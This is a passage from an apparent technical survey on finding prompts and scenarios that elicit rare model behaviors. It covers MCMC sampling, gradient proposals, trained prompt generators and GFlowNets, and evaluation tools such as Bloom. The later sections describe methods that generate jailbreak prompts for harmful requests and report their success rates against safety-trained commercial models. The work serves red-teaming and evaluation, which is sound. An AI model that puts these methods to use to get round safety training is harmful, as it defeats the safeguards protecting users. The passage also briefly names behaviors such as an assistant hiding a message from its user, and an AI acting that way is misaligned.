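Neither acceptance probability can exceed 1, and higher values waste fewer steps. It is therefore best to set the larger of the two to 1, which gives the Metropolis–Hastings rule of accepting the move with probability min(1, R). Metropolis and colleagues introduced the method in 1953. *Computing Bayes* (2020) recounts that Hastings extended it in 1970 to general proposals, including those that favor one direction.

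R depends only on the ratio of q(x′) to q(x), so any constant factor in q cancels. A chain can therefore sample from the posterior even when the probability of the behavior, p(B), is unknown. Wu and Hilton use a chain of this kind to estimate a behavior's rate, but they have to reweight its samples.

For a worked step, suppose the target is the posterior for goblins and the chain is at "Write a story about a castle". The candidate replaces "castle" with "cave". The numbers are invented:

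| | Castle prompt | Cave prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.00000006 | 0.00000002 |
| Elicitation probability | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Product | 1.2 × 10^-10 | 2.4 × 10^-10 |
| Probability of proposing the other prompt | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The cave prompt has twice the posterior probability, but the chain is six times as likely to propose moving to it as moving back. R is therefore 2 × 0.05/0.30, or 1/3. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.21, the chain moves to the cave prompt. If it is 0.60, the chain stays, and the castle prompt counts as a sample again.

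If the ratio left out the forward and reverse move probabilities, m(x′|x) and m(x|x′), it would equal 2. The chain would then always accept the move to the cave prompt and accept the move back half the time. If these were the only two prompts, the chain would visit the cave prompt 12 times as often as the castle prompt, instead of twice as often.

### Using gradients to propose moves

Wu and Hilton turn GCG's ranking into a proposal distribution, because choosing replacement tokens at random would make nearly every candidate worse. Their chain picks a position at random, computes the gradient there, and draws a replacement with probability proportional to the token's reference probability times exp(gradient/T). The chain is more likely to draw high-ranked tokens, but it can draw any token that the reference distribution allows.

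This proposal strongly favors improvements, so the reverse-move probability is essential. Calculating it also requires the gradient at the candidate input, which takes another forward and backward pass. If the gradient's estimates were exact, R would always be 1 and the chain would accept every move. In practice they are approximate, and the acceptance rule corrects for the errors.

In *Oops I Took A Gradient*, Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) choose the position and the replacement together, and they found that a proposal can favor improvements too strongly. Suppose a replacement makes an input 400 times as probable under q, and the alternatives are about equally attractive from either input. If the proposal weights candidates by their full gain, the move has weight 400 and its reverse has weight 1/400, so R is 400/160,000, or 1/400, and the chain almost always stays where it is.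 With the square root of the gain, the weights are 20 and 1/20, and R is 1. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore halve the estimated gain in log probability.

Their method changes one position at a time, which can be slow. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) points out that the method's linear estimates also can't account for interactions between positions. Replacing "castle" or "story" alone might lower the score even if replacing both would raise it. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) proposes changes to several positions in one step. Computing gradients also requires a differentiable score and access to the model's weights. *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (2023) doesn't need a differentiable score. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also avoid gradients. Their chain replaces, inserts or deletes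 tokens, and a language model suggests the new ones.

### Langevin sampling and the return to tokens

Some samplers work on continuous quantities instead of discrete ones. *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* (Robert, 2015) describes one of these, Langevin sampling. Each step moves a short distance along the gradient of log q, then adds Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this would be gradient ascent. Steps of finite size distort the distribution slightly, but the Metropolis–Hastings rule can correct this.

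To apply the method to prompts, the evaluator uses a relaxation, which replaces each token with a continuous point, such as a mixture of tokens or a point in the space where the model represents them. The sampler can then change every position at once. It must later turn the points back into tokens, for example by choosing the nearest one, and the resulting prompt can score much lower than the points did. A mixture of 60% "cave" and 40% "castle" might have a high score even though neither word does. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that optimized points often lie in regions with no valid token.

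Rounding may also distort the sampled proportions, even when the continuous samples are perfect, unless the relaxation was built to preserve them. Measurements made before rounding can miss these problems. Grathwohl and colleagues warn that a chain can appear to explore the continuous space well without exploring the discrete one. The relaxation methods in their tests also didn't scale beyond 200 dimensions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) measures the error again after choosing an actual token, separately from the continuous search. An evaluator should do the same and report only the scores of real prompts.

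### Signs that a chain has not explored enough

The Metropolis–Hastings rule guarantees the right proportions only in the long run. A chain that takes a very long time to reach them is said to mix slowly, and a low acceptance rate can be a sign of this. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that their chains accepted about 2% of moves, which they attribute to starting in regions of high probability. But poor proposals would produce the same rate.

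A higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily better. Robert gives an example where the target distribution has several separate peaks, or modes. With moderately large steps, a chain of 10,000 iterations accepted about half its moves and reproduced the whole distribution. With steps a tenth as large, it accepted over 90% but properly explored only one mode. A common guideline for simple random walks is to aim for about 25%, but it comes from theory about Gaussian distributions and may not suit edits to text.

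Successive samples are also correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of steps divided by

1 + 2 × (sum of the correlations between samples 1, 2, 3, … steps apart)

Suppose a chain accepts 2% of its moves, and each accepted move leads to an unrelated input. Samples k steps apart then have a correlation of 0.98^k, so the divisor is 99 and 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 101 independent samples. A chain that changes only one or two tokens at a time would usually do worse, because its inputs remain similar even after a move.

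The hardest failure to detect is a chain stuck in one mode. A chain that changes one token at a time has to pass through half-edited sentences that few people would write to get from a bedtime story to a dungeon request. If the first such sentence is 10,000 times less probable than the story, and the proposal is symmetric, the chain accepts a move to it on average once in 10,000 attempts. While the chain is stuck, its average score can be steady, and an effective sample size calculated from bedtime stories alone can look excellent.

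Nando Tezoh and colleagues checked convergence by plotting the average log probability over all 371 questions. Chains with two different proposals reached similar values, which the researchers took as evidence of good mixing. But chains in different modes can have similar averages, and both sets of chains began with questions from the same reverse model. A stronger check would compare the kinds of question the chains found for each answer.

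### Parallel chains and tempering

Running several chains reveals some of these problems. Wu and Hilton run 32 at once, discard the first 1,024 steps of each because those depend heavily on the starting point, and keep the next 2,048. If chains from very different starting points end up visiting the same kinds of input in similar proportions, they are probably mixing well. If each chain stays near its starting point, the combined proportions mostly reflect where the evaluator started the chains.

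Agreement is weaker evidence when all the chains start in similar places. If 32 chains began with random prompts from the goblin example, there would be about a 3% chance that any of them began with a bedtime story and about a 0.003% chance that any began with a dungeon request. All 32 could agree and still miss the dungeon requests. It helps to start some chains from known triggering inputs, including ones an optimizer has found.

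The chain can also occasionally propose a completely new input. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) tested three chains for sampling text that has to follow a grammar, and the one that restarted from scratch at every step converged faster than the two that revised their current text. For a very rare behavior, though, a new input from the reference distribution would seldom be good enough to accept.

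Tempering runs chains at different temperatures and occasionally proposes swapping their inputs, because a hot chain crosses improbable regions more easily than a cold one. If the temperature applies to the whole product p(x)p(B|x), raising T from 1 to 2 turns a barrier of 1 in 10,000 into one of 1 in 100. Suppose the cold chain, at T = 1, is at a bedtime story, and the hot chain, at T = 2, is at a dungeon request whose product is a ninth as large. The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the swap with probability (1/9)^(1 − 1/2), or 1/3. The cold chain can then reach the dungeon request without passing through the half-edited sentences.

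Heating the whole product also makes gibberish more probable. With the invented token probabilities from earlier, gibberish is a negligible share of ten-token prompts at T = 1. At T = 2, ignoring the behavior, it would outweigh natural prompts by a factor of about 200 million, because there are so many more strings of gibberish. The temperatures therefore have to rise in small steps, with a chain at each temperature. Heating only the score, as in the formula for q, keeps the text natural but leaves the barriers between natural prompts in place. It also reduces the share of dungeon requests from 8% at T = 1 to 0.09% at T = 2. A graded score can guide a chain toward such rare inputs, and subset simulation relies on such a score to reach rare behavior in stages.

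| | Optimizing for one input | Sampling with Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A score for each candidate; model weights if the search uses gradients | The same, plus ratios of reference probabilities and the probability of each move in both directions |
| Cost | In Beyer and colleagues, 35 to 392 responses' worth of computation per step | At least one scored candidate per step, even if the chain rejects it; often many steps for each effectively independent sample |
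| Diversity | One input per run; restarts may find others, in no known proportions | All kinds in proportion to the target if the chains mix; otherwise mainly kinds near the starting points |
| What a success supports | "This input triggers the behavior", once someone has checked fresh responses | "These kinds of input account for roughly these shares of the behavior", if T = 1, the score is the log elicitation probability and chains from different starts agree |
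| What finding nothing supports | "This search found no triggering input within this budget" | "These chains reached no triggering input from these starting points" |
| Behavior probability | Unknown | Unknown without a further calculation |

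## Training a model to generate triggering inputs

Optimizers and Markov chains start from scratch for every new behavior. Amortized inference does most of the computation once, by training a second model to write prompts for any target y the evaluator supplies, whether an exact response or a description of one. The trained generator defines a distribution over prompts, q(x|y), which ideally equals the posterior p(x|y) for every y. Sampling prompts for a new target then takes only as much compute as running any other language model.

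Li and colleagues train their generator models, called investigators, in three steps. They fine-tune a model to predict prompts from responses, reward it for prompts that produce the target behavior, and then repeat the second step with a penalty on strategies it has already found.

### Learning to run the model backward

The first step relies on how easy it is to generate a response from a given prompt. Li and colleagues run the target model on prompts from a dataset, then train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. For one experiment, they used a million passages of web text and had Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, write the continuations.

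This step alone aims at the right distribution. Among pairs with response y, prompts appear in proportion to p(x|y), with the dataset as the reference distribution. Training maximizes the average of log q(x|y) over the pairs, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough investigator, q equals the posterior p(x|y) at the maximum. Leaving out a kind of prompt sharply lowers this average, because log q(x|y) goes to minus infinity as the probability q assigns to a prompt in the data goes to zero.

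Rare behaviors hardly appear in the data. In the goblin example, a million pairs would include about 12 goblins, about 10 from bedtime stories and one from each other kind of prompt. For rarer behaviors, the investigator has to extrapolate from ordinary responses, which works well for only some targets. When an investigator with only this training wrote 25 prompts, at least one succeeded in 81.7% of cases where the target was a common misconception, but in only 2.6% where it was an exact harmful sentence.

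Other reverse models differ in how they learn and in what counts as success. *PTP* (2026) trains a model on reversed text to predict the previous token, and accepts any prompt whose responses come close enough to the target. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) tries to recover the exact prompt that someone used. In one case, its model recovered a question about streaming services and the music industry word for word. In another, the original prompt asked for an email to a friend about vacation plans, and the model returned "I am planning to go on vacation next month." Even if the model recovered every prompt perfectly, an evaluator would still not know which other prompts lead to the same response.

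### The objective and its optimum

In the second step, Li and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for each target response, and the researchers compare them in pairs to see which makes the target response more probable. DPO trains the investigator to favor the better prompts without moving too far from a reference model.

For a fixed target y, the objective behind this step is

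L(q) = E[log p(y|x)] + β₁ H(q) − β₂ H(q, p)

where E is the average over prompts drawn from q. The first term rewards prompts that work. The entropy, H(q) = −E[log q(x|y)], is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The cross-entropy, H(q, p) = −E[log p(x)], is high when its prompts are improbable under the reference distribution. For p(x), Li and colleagues use the probability that the target model itself gives to the text of the prompt. Writing out the three terms together gives

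L(q) = E[log p(y|x) + β₂ log p(x) − β₁ log q(x|y)]

Now set both coefficients to 1. By Bayes' rule, p(x)p(y|x) equals p(y)p(x|y), so

L(q) = log p(y) − E[log (q(x|y) / p(x|y))]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the investigator samples from the posterior. Fitting a distribution this way is called variational inference. L(q) equals log p(y) at the optimum and is lower everywhere else, so some estimators use it as a lower bound on the log of the behavior probability.

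For other coefficients, dividing the objective by β₁ puts it in the same form, and the optimum is

q*(x|y) ∝ p(x)^(β₂/β₁) · p(y|x)^(1/β₁)

When the coefficients are equal, this is the tempered distribution from the previous section, with T = β₁. When they differ, the prior is tempered too. The table shows the optimum for the goblin example, treating each kind of prompt as a single input.

| β₁ | β₂ | Power of the prior | Power of the likelihood | A: dungeon | B: bedtime | C: other |
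|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 22% | 78% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 5/3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.0001% |

Li and colleagues used 0.6 and 0.1 for web text, and 0.2 and 0.1 for misconceptions. With such values, the result also depends on how many wordings each kind of prompt has, because raising probabilities to a power below 1 favors kinds whose probability is split among many wordings. Suppose again that the dungeon request has one wording and the bedtime stories have a million equally common ones. At 0.6 and 0.1, the bedtime stories would outweigh the dungeon request by about 175 to 1, instead of the other way around. Gibberish also gains weight, as it does when the whole product is tempered. Li and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained language model helps keep the prompts more fluent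 than the objective requires.

The training procedure also differs from the formula, which penalizes distance from p(x). In the algorithm, DPO instead penalizes distance from the current investigator, which has already been trained to fit its prompts to the response. If that investigator already matched the posterior, another step with a coefficient of 1 would multiply by the likelihood a second time.

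### Why the training drops kinds of prompt

Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only one or a few kinds of triggering input. Li and colleagues saw this in some DPO runs, where the investigator mostly learned to prompt the target model to repeat the target text. On web text, DPO lowered the entropy from 0.90 to 0.40.

One cause is an optimum that is too narrow, as in the third row of the table. The other, which can occur even when both coefficients are 1, is that the objective uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the generator's own prompts. Suppose a generator writes only bedtime stories, which make up 84% of the posterior, and gives them the right relative probabilities. Its reverse KL divergence from the posterior is only log(1/0.84), or 0.17, although it misses two of the three kinds of prompt. The first training step uses the forward KL divergence, which averages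 over prompts in the data, and the same generator would have an infinite loss there.

A generator can also get stuck on a minor kind of prompt. If it writes only dungeon requests, its divergence is 2.6, and adding bedtime stories would lower that considerably. But if it writes the dungeon requests in the right proportions, they all score equally well relative to how often it writes them, so comparing them gives no signal to change. That signal can come only after the generator writes a bedtime story. If one prompt in a million is a bedtime story and each training batch has 32 prompts, one appears in about every 31,000 batches.

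*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) points out a further problem with DPO. DPO only ranks prompts and has no fixed target probability, so it tends to keep shifting probability toward the preferred prompts.

### Penalizing strategies already found

The third step of Li and colleagues addresses the collapse directly. They run DPO again from the fine-tuned model, but with the reward

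log p(y|x) − λ log q_prev(x|y), where λ = β₁ − β₂

Here q_prev is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. With λ = 0.5, a prompt that the earlier investigators were a million times less likely to write than another gets a bonus, relative to that other prompt, equivalent to a thousandfold increase in elicitation probability.

The reward comes from rearranging the objective:

L(q) = E[log p(y|x)] + (β₁ − β₂) H(q) − β₂ KL(q‖p)

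The Frank–Wolfe method (1956) replaces the first two terms with a linear approximation around the current average. Its slope for each prompt is the reward above, apart from a constant. DPO then trains a new investigator to approximately maximize the reward minus the remaining KL term, and the new investigator is added to the average.

When β₁ = β₂, λ is zero and the penalty disappears. This includes the case where both are 1 and the objective is the posterior, so the method can push the investigator toward new strategies only if the objective is something else. Because of the averaging, each investigator supplies a quarter of the prompts after four rounds, even if its strategy accounts for 1% of the posterior. That suits an evaluator who wants to find every kind of prompt, but the shares are a poor measure of how often each kind would cause the behavior.

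For a target text about red pandas, the first-round investigator wrote a prompt that nearly repeated the text. The second-round investigator listed facts about the animal's size, weight and common names, and the third-round investigator wrote the opening of a news item that the target text could continue.

The table gives the results on versions of Llama-3.1 8B. Success means that at least one of 25 prompts worked.

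| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | All rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 574 exact harmful sentences: success | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Same test: entropy | 0.35 | 0.11 | 3.42 |
| 50 harmful requests: success | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Same test: entropy | 0.33 | 0.30 | 2.08 |
| 3,600 misconceptions: success | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 3,804 signs of mental disorders: success | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

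The combined investigators match DPO's success with far higher entropy. However, entropy also rises when the wording varies for no reason, so it doesn't directly measure the number of strategies, and some of the printed prompts from later rounds are partly garbled. The misconception test gives better evidence that the rounds complement each other. Using 75 prompts, 25 from each of three rounds, raised success to 93%.

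The last two tests specify the target behavior with a rubric instead of an exact text. One investigator writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and a second searches for a prompt that elicits it. For the misconception that red capes anger bulls, the pair produced a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target model answered that the cape's color helps stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. Training a single investigator directly on the rubric score worked much worse.

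The prompts used for fine-tuning also affected how well the generated prompts worked on other models. Li and colleagues mostly fine-tuned on WildChat, which may contain attacks written by people. The generated prompts then succeeded for up to 28% of harmful requests on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations, these figures fell to at most 8% and 0%, although success on the original target stayed at 100%.

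### Sampling in proportion to a reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a model trained to build an object piece by piece so that the probability of each finished object is proportional to a chosen reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, used this method to find prompts with toxic responses. Their reward for a prompt is

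R(x) = exp(average of log c / β) · p(x)^(1/γ)

where c is a judge's probability that a response is toxic, and p(x) comes from a language model. The positive constants β and γ set how strongly each factor counts.

If both constants are 1, this resembles prior times likelihood, except that the judge's factor isn't the elicitation probability. Suppose the judge scores toxic responses 0.99 and harmless ones 0.001, and half the responses to a prompt are toxic. The average score is about 0.5, but exponentiating the average logarithm gives about 0.03. The reward therefore favors prompts that work nearly every time over those that work half the time. Small values of β strengthen this preference. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 1, and at 0.1 the judge's factor is raised to the tenth power.

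To train the generator, they minimize the trajectory balance loss:

(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

Z is a number learned together with the generator. The loss is zero for every prompt only if q(x) = R(x)/Z, which makes Z the sum of the rewards over all prompts. If the reward were exactly prior times likelihood, Z would be the behavior probability.

Unlike the reverse KL divergence, this loss can use prompts from any source, including a collection of prompts found earlier. Suppose the generator writes dungeon requests with a probability of only one in a million, but the collection contains one. If that is the only possible dungeon request and Z is correct, its loss is about 126, so training strongly raises its probability. Without examples of the prompts it rarely writes, the generator can still collapse. For example, a generator that writes only dungeon requests could set Z to 0.0000009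 and have no loss on any of its own prompts, although the true Z is 13 times higher.

The method worked on target models without safety training, but its success rate was much lower on models with it, probably because so few prompts earned a high reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they fine-tune the original language model on the first-stage prompts that scored above a threshold for both toxicity and fluency. The second stage took two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first. On Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, it raised the share of prompts that succeeded from 11.6% to 85.2%.

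REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached a 98.5% success rate on the same model but wrote almost the same prompt every time. Its prompts worked on only one of ten other models, while those from the two-stage method worked on all ten, with success rates from 23% to 77%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 81% of the two-stage prompts worked, and the average cosine distance between prompts was 0.83 (0 would mean that the vectors representing them all point in the same direction).

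The second stage gives every stored prompt equal weight, so the final generator no longer samples in proportion to the reward. The share of each kind of prompt depends on how many acceptable prompts of that kind the first stage happened to find.

Later studies found that GFlowNets also collapse. Kwon and colleagues trained several generators against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, drew 1,024 prompts from each, and counted clusters of similar prompts among the successful ones.

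| Method | Successful prompts | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 91.7% | 3 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 93.8% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 (a larger model, not retrained for this target) | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Their method compares prompts in pairs, which makes Z cancel out, and ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise. The biggest change is to the prior. Instead of multiplying the reward by p(x), they give zero reward to prompts whose least probable tokens fall below a cutoff and treat all other prompts as equally likely. In a separate comparison, this raised the number of clusters from 14 to 67 with the old loss and from 20 to 108 with the new one. Most of the added diversity came from changing the target distribution, not from sampling the same one better. With neither the prior nor the cutoff, both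 versions drifted into gibberish and found nothing.

Prompts can also differ in wording and still belong to one kind. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that GFlowNets and older methods converged on a single category of hazard, while its own method reached 6 of the 11 categories. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) tested GFlowNets in Turkish and English and found a high success rate but very similar prompts. The paper argues that the prompts' high toxicity makes up for their similarity. It might for an evaluator who needs one triggering input, but not for one who wants to cover the different kinds.

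### Variational inference with a black-box target

*VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the objective with both coefficients equal to 1, but assumes that the evaluator can see only the target model's responses and so can't compute p(y|x). It replaces p(y|x) with a judge's score for one sampled response. REINFORCE needs only these scores and the generator's own probabilities, so the target model can be a commercial service.

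The prior is the generator before training, which is Vicuna-7B instructed to disguise a harmful request and given a list of ways to do so. The method therefore looks for prompts that are likely among such disguised requests, which ordinary users may very rarely write. Lochab and colleagues multiply the KL divergence from the prior by 0.8 (the second row of the table of coefficients). The success rate was 94% with this coefficient, 76.5% with no KL term and 87.5% with a coefficient of 1.2. They chose 0.8 for its success rate, not because it brought the samples closer to a posterior.

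The method succeeded on 70.0% of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark when tested on Vicuna-7B, 53.3% on GPT-3.5 and 10.8% on Llama 2 7B. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 100 prompts for each of 50 requests. These prompts shared fewer word sequences with each other than prompts from GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN did, two methods that start from templates written by people. Given 1,250 seconds per request, the method found over five times as many successful prompts as GPTFuzzer and 2.5 times as many as AutoDAN.

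This is amortized inference in a narrower sense than in Li and colleagues' work, because each new behavior requires a new training run. Training stops at the first success because longer training made the generator degenerate, so the generator may still be far from the optimum. If the target model refuses every prompt in a batch, the scores are all about equally low and do little to guide training.

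### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

Most language models write from left to right, so they can't easily generate a prompt from a given response. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps, using the text on both sides. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) fixes the desired response and has such a model fill in the prompt. This needs no training for the target model or behavior, because the diffusion model has already learned which prompts and responses go together.

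The samples approximate the posterior of the text the diffusion model learned from, not of the target model. The paper analyzes when this is good enough to find a triggering input. If a sampled prompt works with probability α, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − α)^N. It then shows that

α ≥ (share of suitable prompts in a common reference posterior) − ε₁

where ε₁ is the largest error the diffusion model makes in the probability of any set of prompts. "Suitable" prompts must succeed by a margin that allows for the target model's own differences from the reference. If they make up 20% of the reference posterior and ε₁ is 5%, then α is at least 15%, and 20 samples have a 96% chance of including a success.

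The same bound does not ensure coverage. A diffusion model could omit a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the posterior and still have an ε₁ of only 0.1%.

The paper tested the method on 100 harmful requests, with 2,000 prompts for each. On each of three ordinary open models, at least one prompt worked for every request. On three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training against attacks, at least one worked for 88% to 100% of requests. With 100 prompts per request, the method succeeded on GPT-5 for 53% of requests, compared with 13% for the next best method. Its prompts were also less similar to each other than those of the other methods. With 2,000 attempts per request, some successes may be false alarms, but Best-of-N, the other sampling method in the comparison, also had 2,000 attempts and succeeded for only 2% to 77% of requests on the three hardened Llama models.

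Diffusion models trained on more text did better, which fits the analysis. Those fine-tuned to answer questions did poorly, apparently because they had lost the ability to work backward. According to the paper, follow-up work by Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate further by training the diffusion model to prefer prompts with harmful responses. Such training makes a generator more effective but, like DPO, can move it further from the posterior.

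### Checking the claim of posterior sampling

Li and colleagues say they train their investigators to "emulate the posterior distribution over the prompts", and the papers on the other methods make similar claims. To use the sampled prompts as evidence about which kinds of prompt cause a behavior, an evaluator needs to know which prior and likelihood define the posterior, and whether the samples follow it.

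| Method | Prior | Likelihood | Comparison with a known distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Target model's probability for the prompt, to the power 1/6 or 1/2 in two tests | To the power 5/3 or 5 in the same tests | None |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Initial generator, to the power 1/γ | Judge's score, to the power 1/β; the second stage then weights all stored prompts equally | None |
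| Lochab and colleagues | Initial generator with attack instructions | Judge's score, to the power 1.25 | None |
| Kwon and colleagues | Equal for all fluent prompts | Average judge's score | Only on a 16 × 16 grid with four peaks |
| *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* | Text the diffusion model learned from | Implied by the same text, not the target model | None |

All five state a prior, but none uses a record of what people ask or compares its prompts with a known posterior. The sampling method can also distort the samples. Li and colleagues sample at a reduced temperature, discard improbable tokens, and report the best of 25 prompts. The diffusion model chooses its most probable token at every step.

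Li and colleagues already had the data to check directly whether the investigator samples from the posterior. They took 4,096 passages of web text, had the target model continue each one, and asked the investigator for prompts that would produce the same continuations. With web text as the prior, each original passage is an exact sample from the posterior for its continuation. If the investigator also sampled from that posterior, the original would be statistically indistinguishable from the investigator's prompts. Among the original and 25 unselected samples from the investigator, the original would have the highest elicitation probability in about 1 case in 26.

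Li and colleagues instead aimed for prompts that score at least as well as the original. In a similar test with rubrics, their investigators' average score was −0.70, slightly better than the originals' −0.77. That is a success for elicitation, but a generator that reliably beats the originals is sampling from a narrower distribution than the posterior, unless the improvement comes from picking the best of several prompts.

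This check only covers responses that the target model commonly gives. For a specific behavior that isn't too rare, plain Monte Carlo can supply the exact samples. If the behavior occurs once in 1,000 responses, a million runs on prompts from the reference distribution would yield about 1,000 triggering prompts. The evaluator could sort these and 1,000 prompts from the generator into categories and compare the share in each. If dungeon requests made up 90% of the generator's prompts but 8% of the exact samples, the generator would still be useful for finding triggering inputs, but its proportions would be wrong.

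## Searching over scenarios and environments

The searches described so far look for one prompt that gets one response. Many behaviors that worry evaluators, such as an AI assistant hiding a message from its user, only appear over a longer series of actions. The input is then a scenario, which includes the target model's instructions, its tools, the emails or files it can read, and often a user played by another language model.

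The evaluator fixes only the start of such an interaction. The target model takes an action a₁, the environment returns an observation o₁ (a reply, a file, an error message), the model acts again, and so on. The probability of a whole transcript is

p(x) · π(a₁|x) · e(o₁|x, a₁) · π(a₂|x, a₁, o₁) · e(o₂|x, a₁, o₁, a₂) · …

where x is the scenario, π is the target model and e is the environment. The elicitation probability p(B|x) is now a sum over all the transcripts that show the behavior, so it depends on the environment as well as the model. Two models given the same scenario also see different inputs from the second turn on, because their own actions differ.

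It is hard to correct for an artificial environment with importance weights. If a simulator replaces the real environment, the target model's factors cancel out of the weight, but every observation still contributes a factor equal to its real probability divided by its simulated probability. If each of 20 observations in a transcript is twice as probable in the simulator as in reality, the weight is about one in a million. In practice, nobody can compute the weight, because the probabilities of real users' and tools' responses are unknown.

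A run can also take hundreds of turns, so evaluators may have only 25 runs of a scenario. If none of the 25 shows the behavior, its true rate could still be as high as 11%. Evaluators usually lack a reference distribution too. They can count bedtime stories in WildChat, but no public record shows the share of workplaces in which an AI email assistant reads that it is about to be replaced.

### A failure predictor for control agents

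*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early study, tested agents that had learned to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. Each trial took fairly little compute. The input was the shape of the track for the car and the starting pose for the humanoid, drawn from a fixed reference distribution. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell.

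The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 episodes, about as many as its entire training, would contain only about three falls, too few to learn from. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so the researchers used the failures recorded during training to fit a predictor, f(x), of the chance of failure from each starting point. Only the predictor's relative values matter, so it can overestimate every chance by the same factor. But the method assumes that the weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one.

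To find a failure, the researchers drew many starting points, ran the agent on the one with the highest f(x), and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took 33 episodes for the humanoid instead of 110,000, and 5 for the car instead of 1,000. A simpler method, which reran the starting points that had caused failures in training, typically took about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. It found no failures for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle all of those starting points.

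The same predictor helps to estimate the failure rate. With one run per starting point, the most efficient proposal distribution is proportional to p(x)√f(x) if f is accurate. In the goblin example, this is the distribution at a temperature of 2, where 91% of the runs use ordinary prompts, which make up only 8% of the posterior. Drawing from the posterior would be no more accurate than plain Monte Carlo, because the occasional failure at a point with a tiny f(x) would have a very large weight. With the square root, 15,000 humanoid episodes were enough to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

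Uesato and colleagues argue that this also demonstrates good coverage, since undersampling any kind of failure would make the estimates vary wildly. That holds over many repetitions, and they could check the results against as many as 20 million plain episodes. In a single short test, however, a kind of failure with f(x) near zero may never turn up, leaving an estimate that is too low but looks stable, a risk they acknowledge. Their rates describe the simulator's tracks and poses, as intended, not real roads.

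### Bloom's four stages

For language models, evaluators usually have a generator of scenarios instead of a fixed distribution. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an open-source tool from Anthropic that turns a description of a behavior into a test. The evaluator supplies a seed, a file with the description, any example transcripts and the settings. Language models then carry out four stages:

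1. **Understanding.** A model reads the seed and writes a fuller account of the behavior and how it might arise.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user, a system prompt for the target model and an environment. A diversity setting of 0.2 gives a suite of 50 made up of ten basic scenarios and four variations on each.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and makes up the tools' replies, adapting to the target model until the behavior appears or the turns run out.
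4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior, and another model summarizes the suite.

The elicitation rate is the share of rollouts that score at least 7. It is the average elicitation probability over the scenarios that Bloom generates, whereas an elicitation probability is defined for one fixed input. If half of Bloom's scenarios in the goblin example were dungeon requests and half were bedtime stories, the elicitation rate would be 45.5%, about 38,000 times the behavior probability.

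The rate therefore describes the generator's scenarios, and it changes with the generator. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4's leaned more toward the Democrats than any other model's. The choice of model for the rollouts mattered too. One test model had instructions to grow steadily peppier during a conversation. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, this test model scored on average only about 1 point higher than an ordinary model. With the other rollout models, the difference was about 6 points.

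Comparisons between target models are more stable, though how stable depends on which setting changes. The researchers ranked four Claude models by how much they favored themselves when acting as neutral judges, then changed Bloom's settings and ranked them again. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but only 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored itself least in nearly every configuration.

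Nobody knows the true rates, so the researchers tested Bloom on ten models, each instructed to show a particular quirk. For nine of the quirks, Bloom scored the models clearly higher with the instructions than without them. For the tenth, self-promotion, the model showed the quirk about as often without the instructions. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, but it can't show that a rate of 30% would hold outside Bloom's scenarios.

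### Adding optimization pressure

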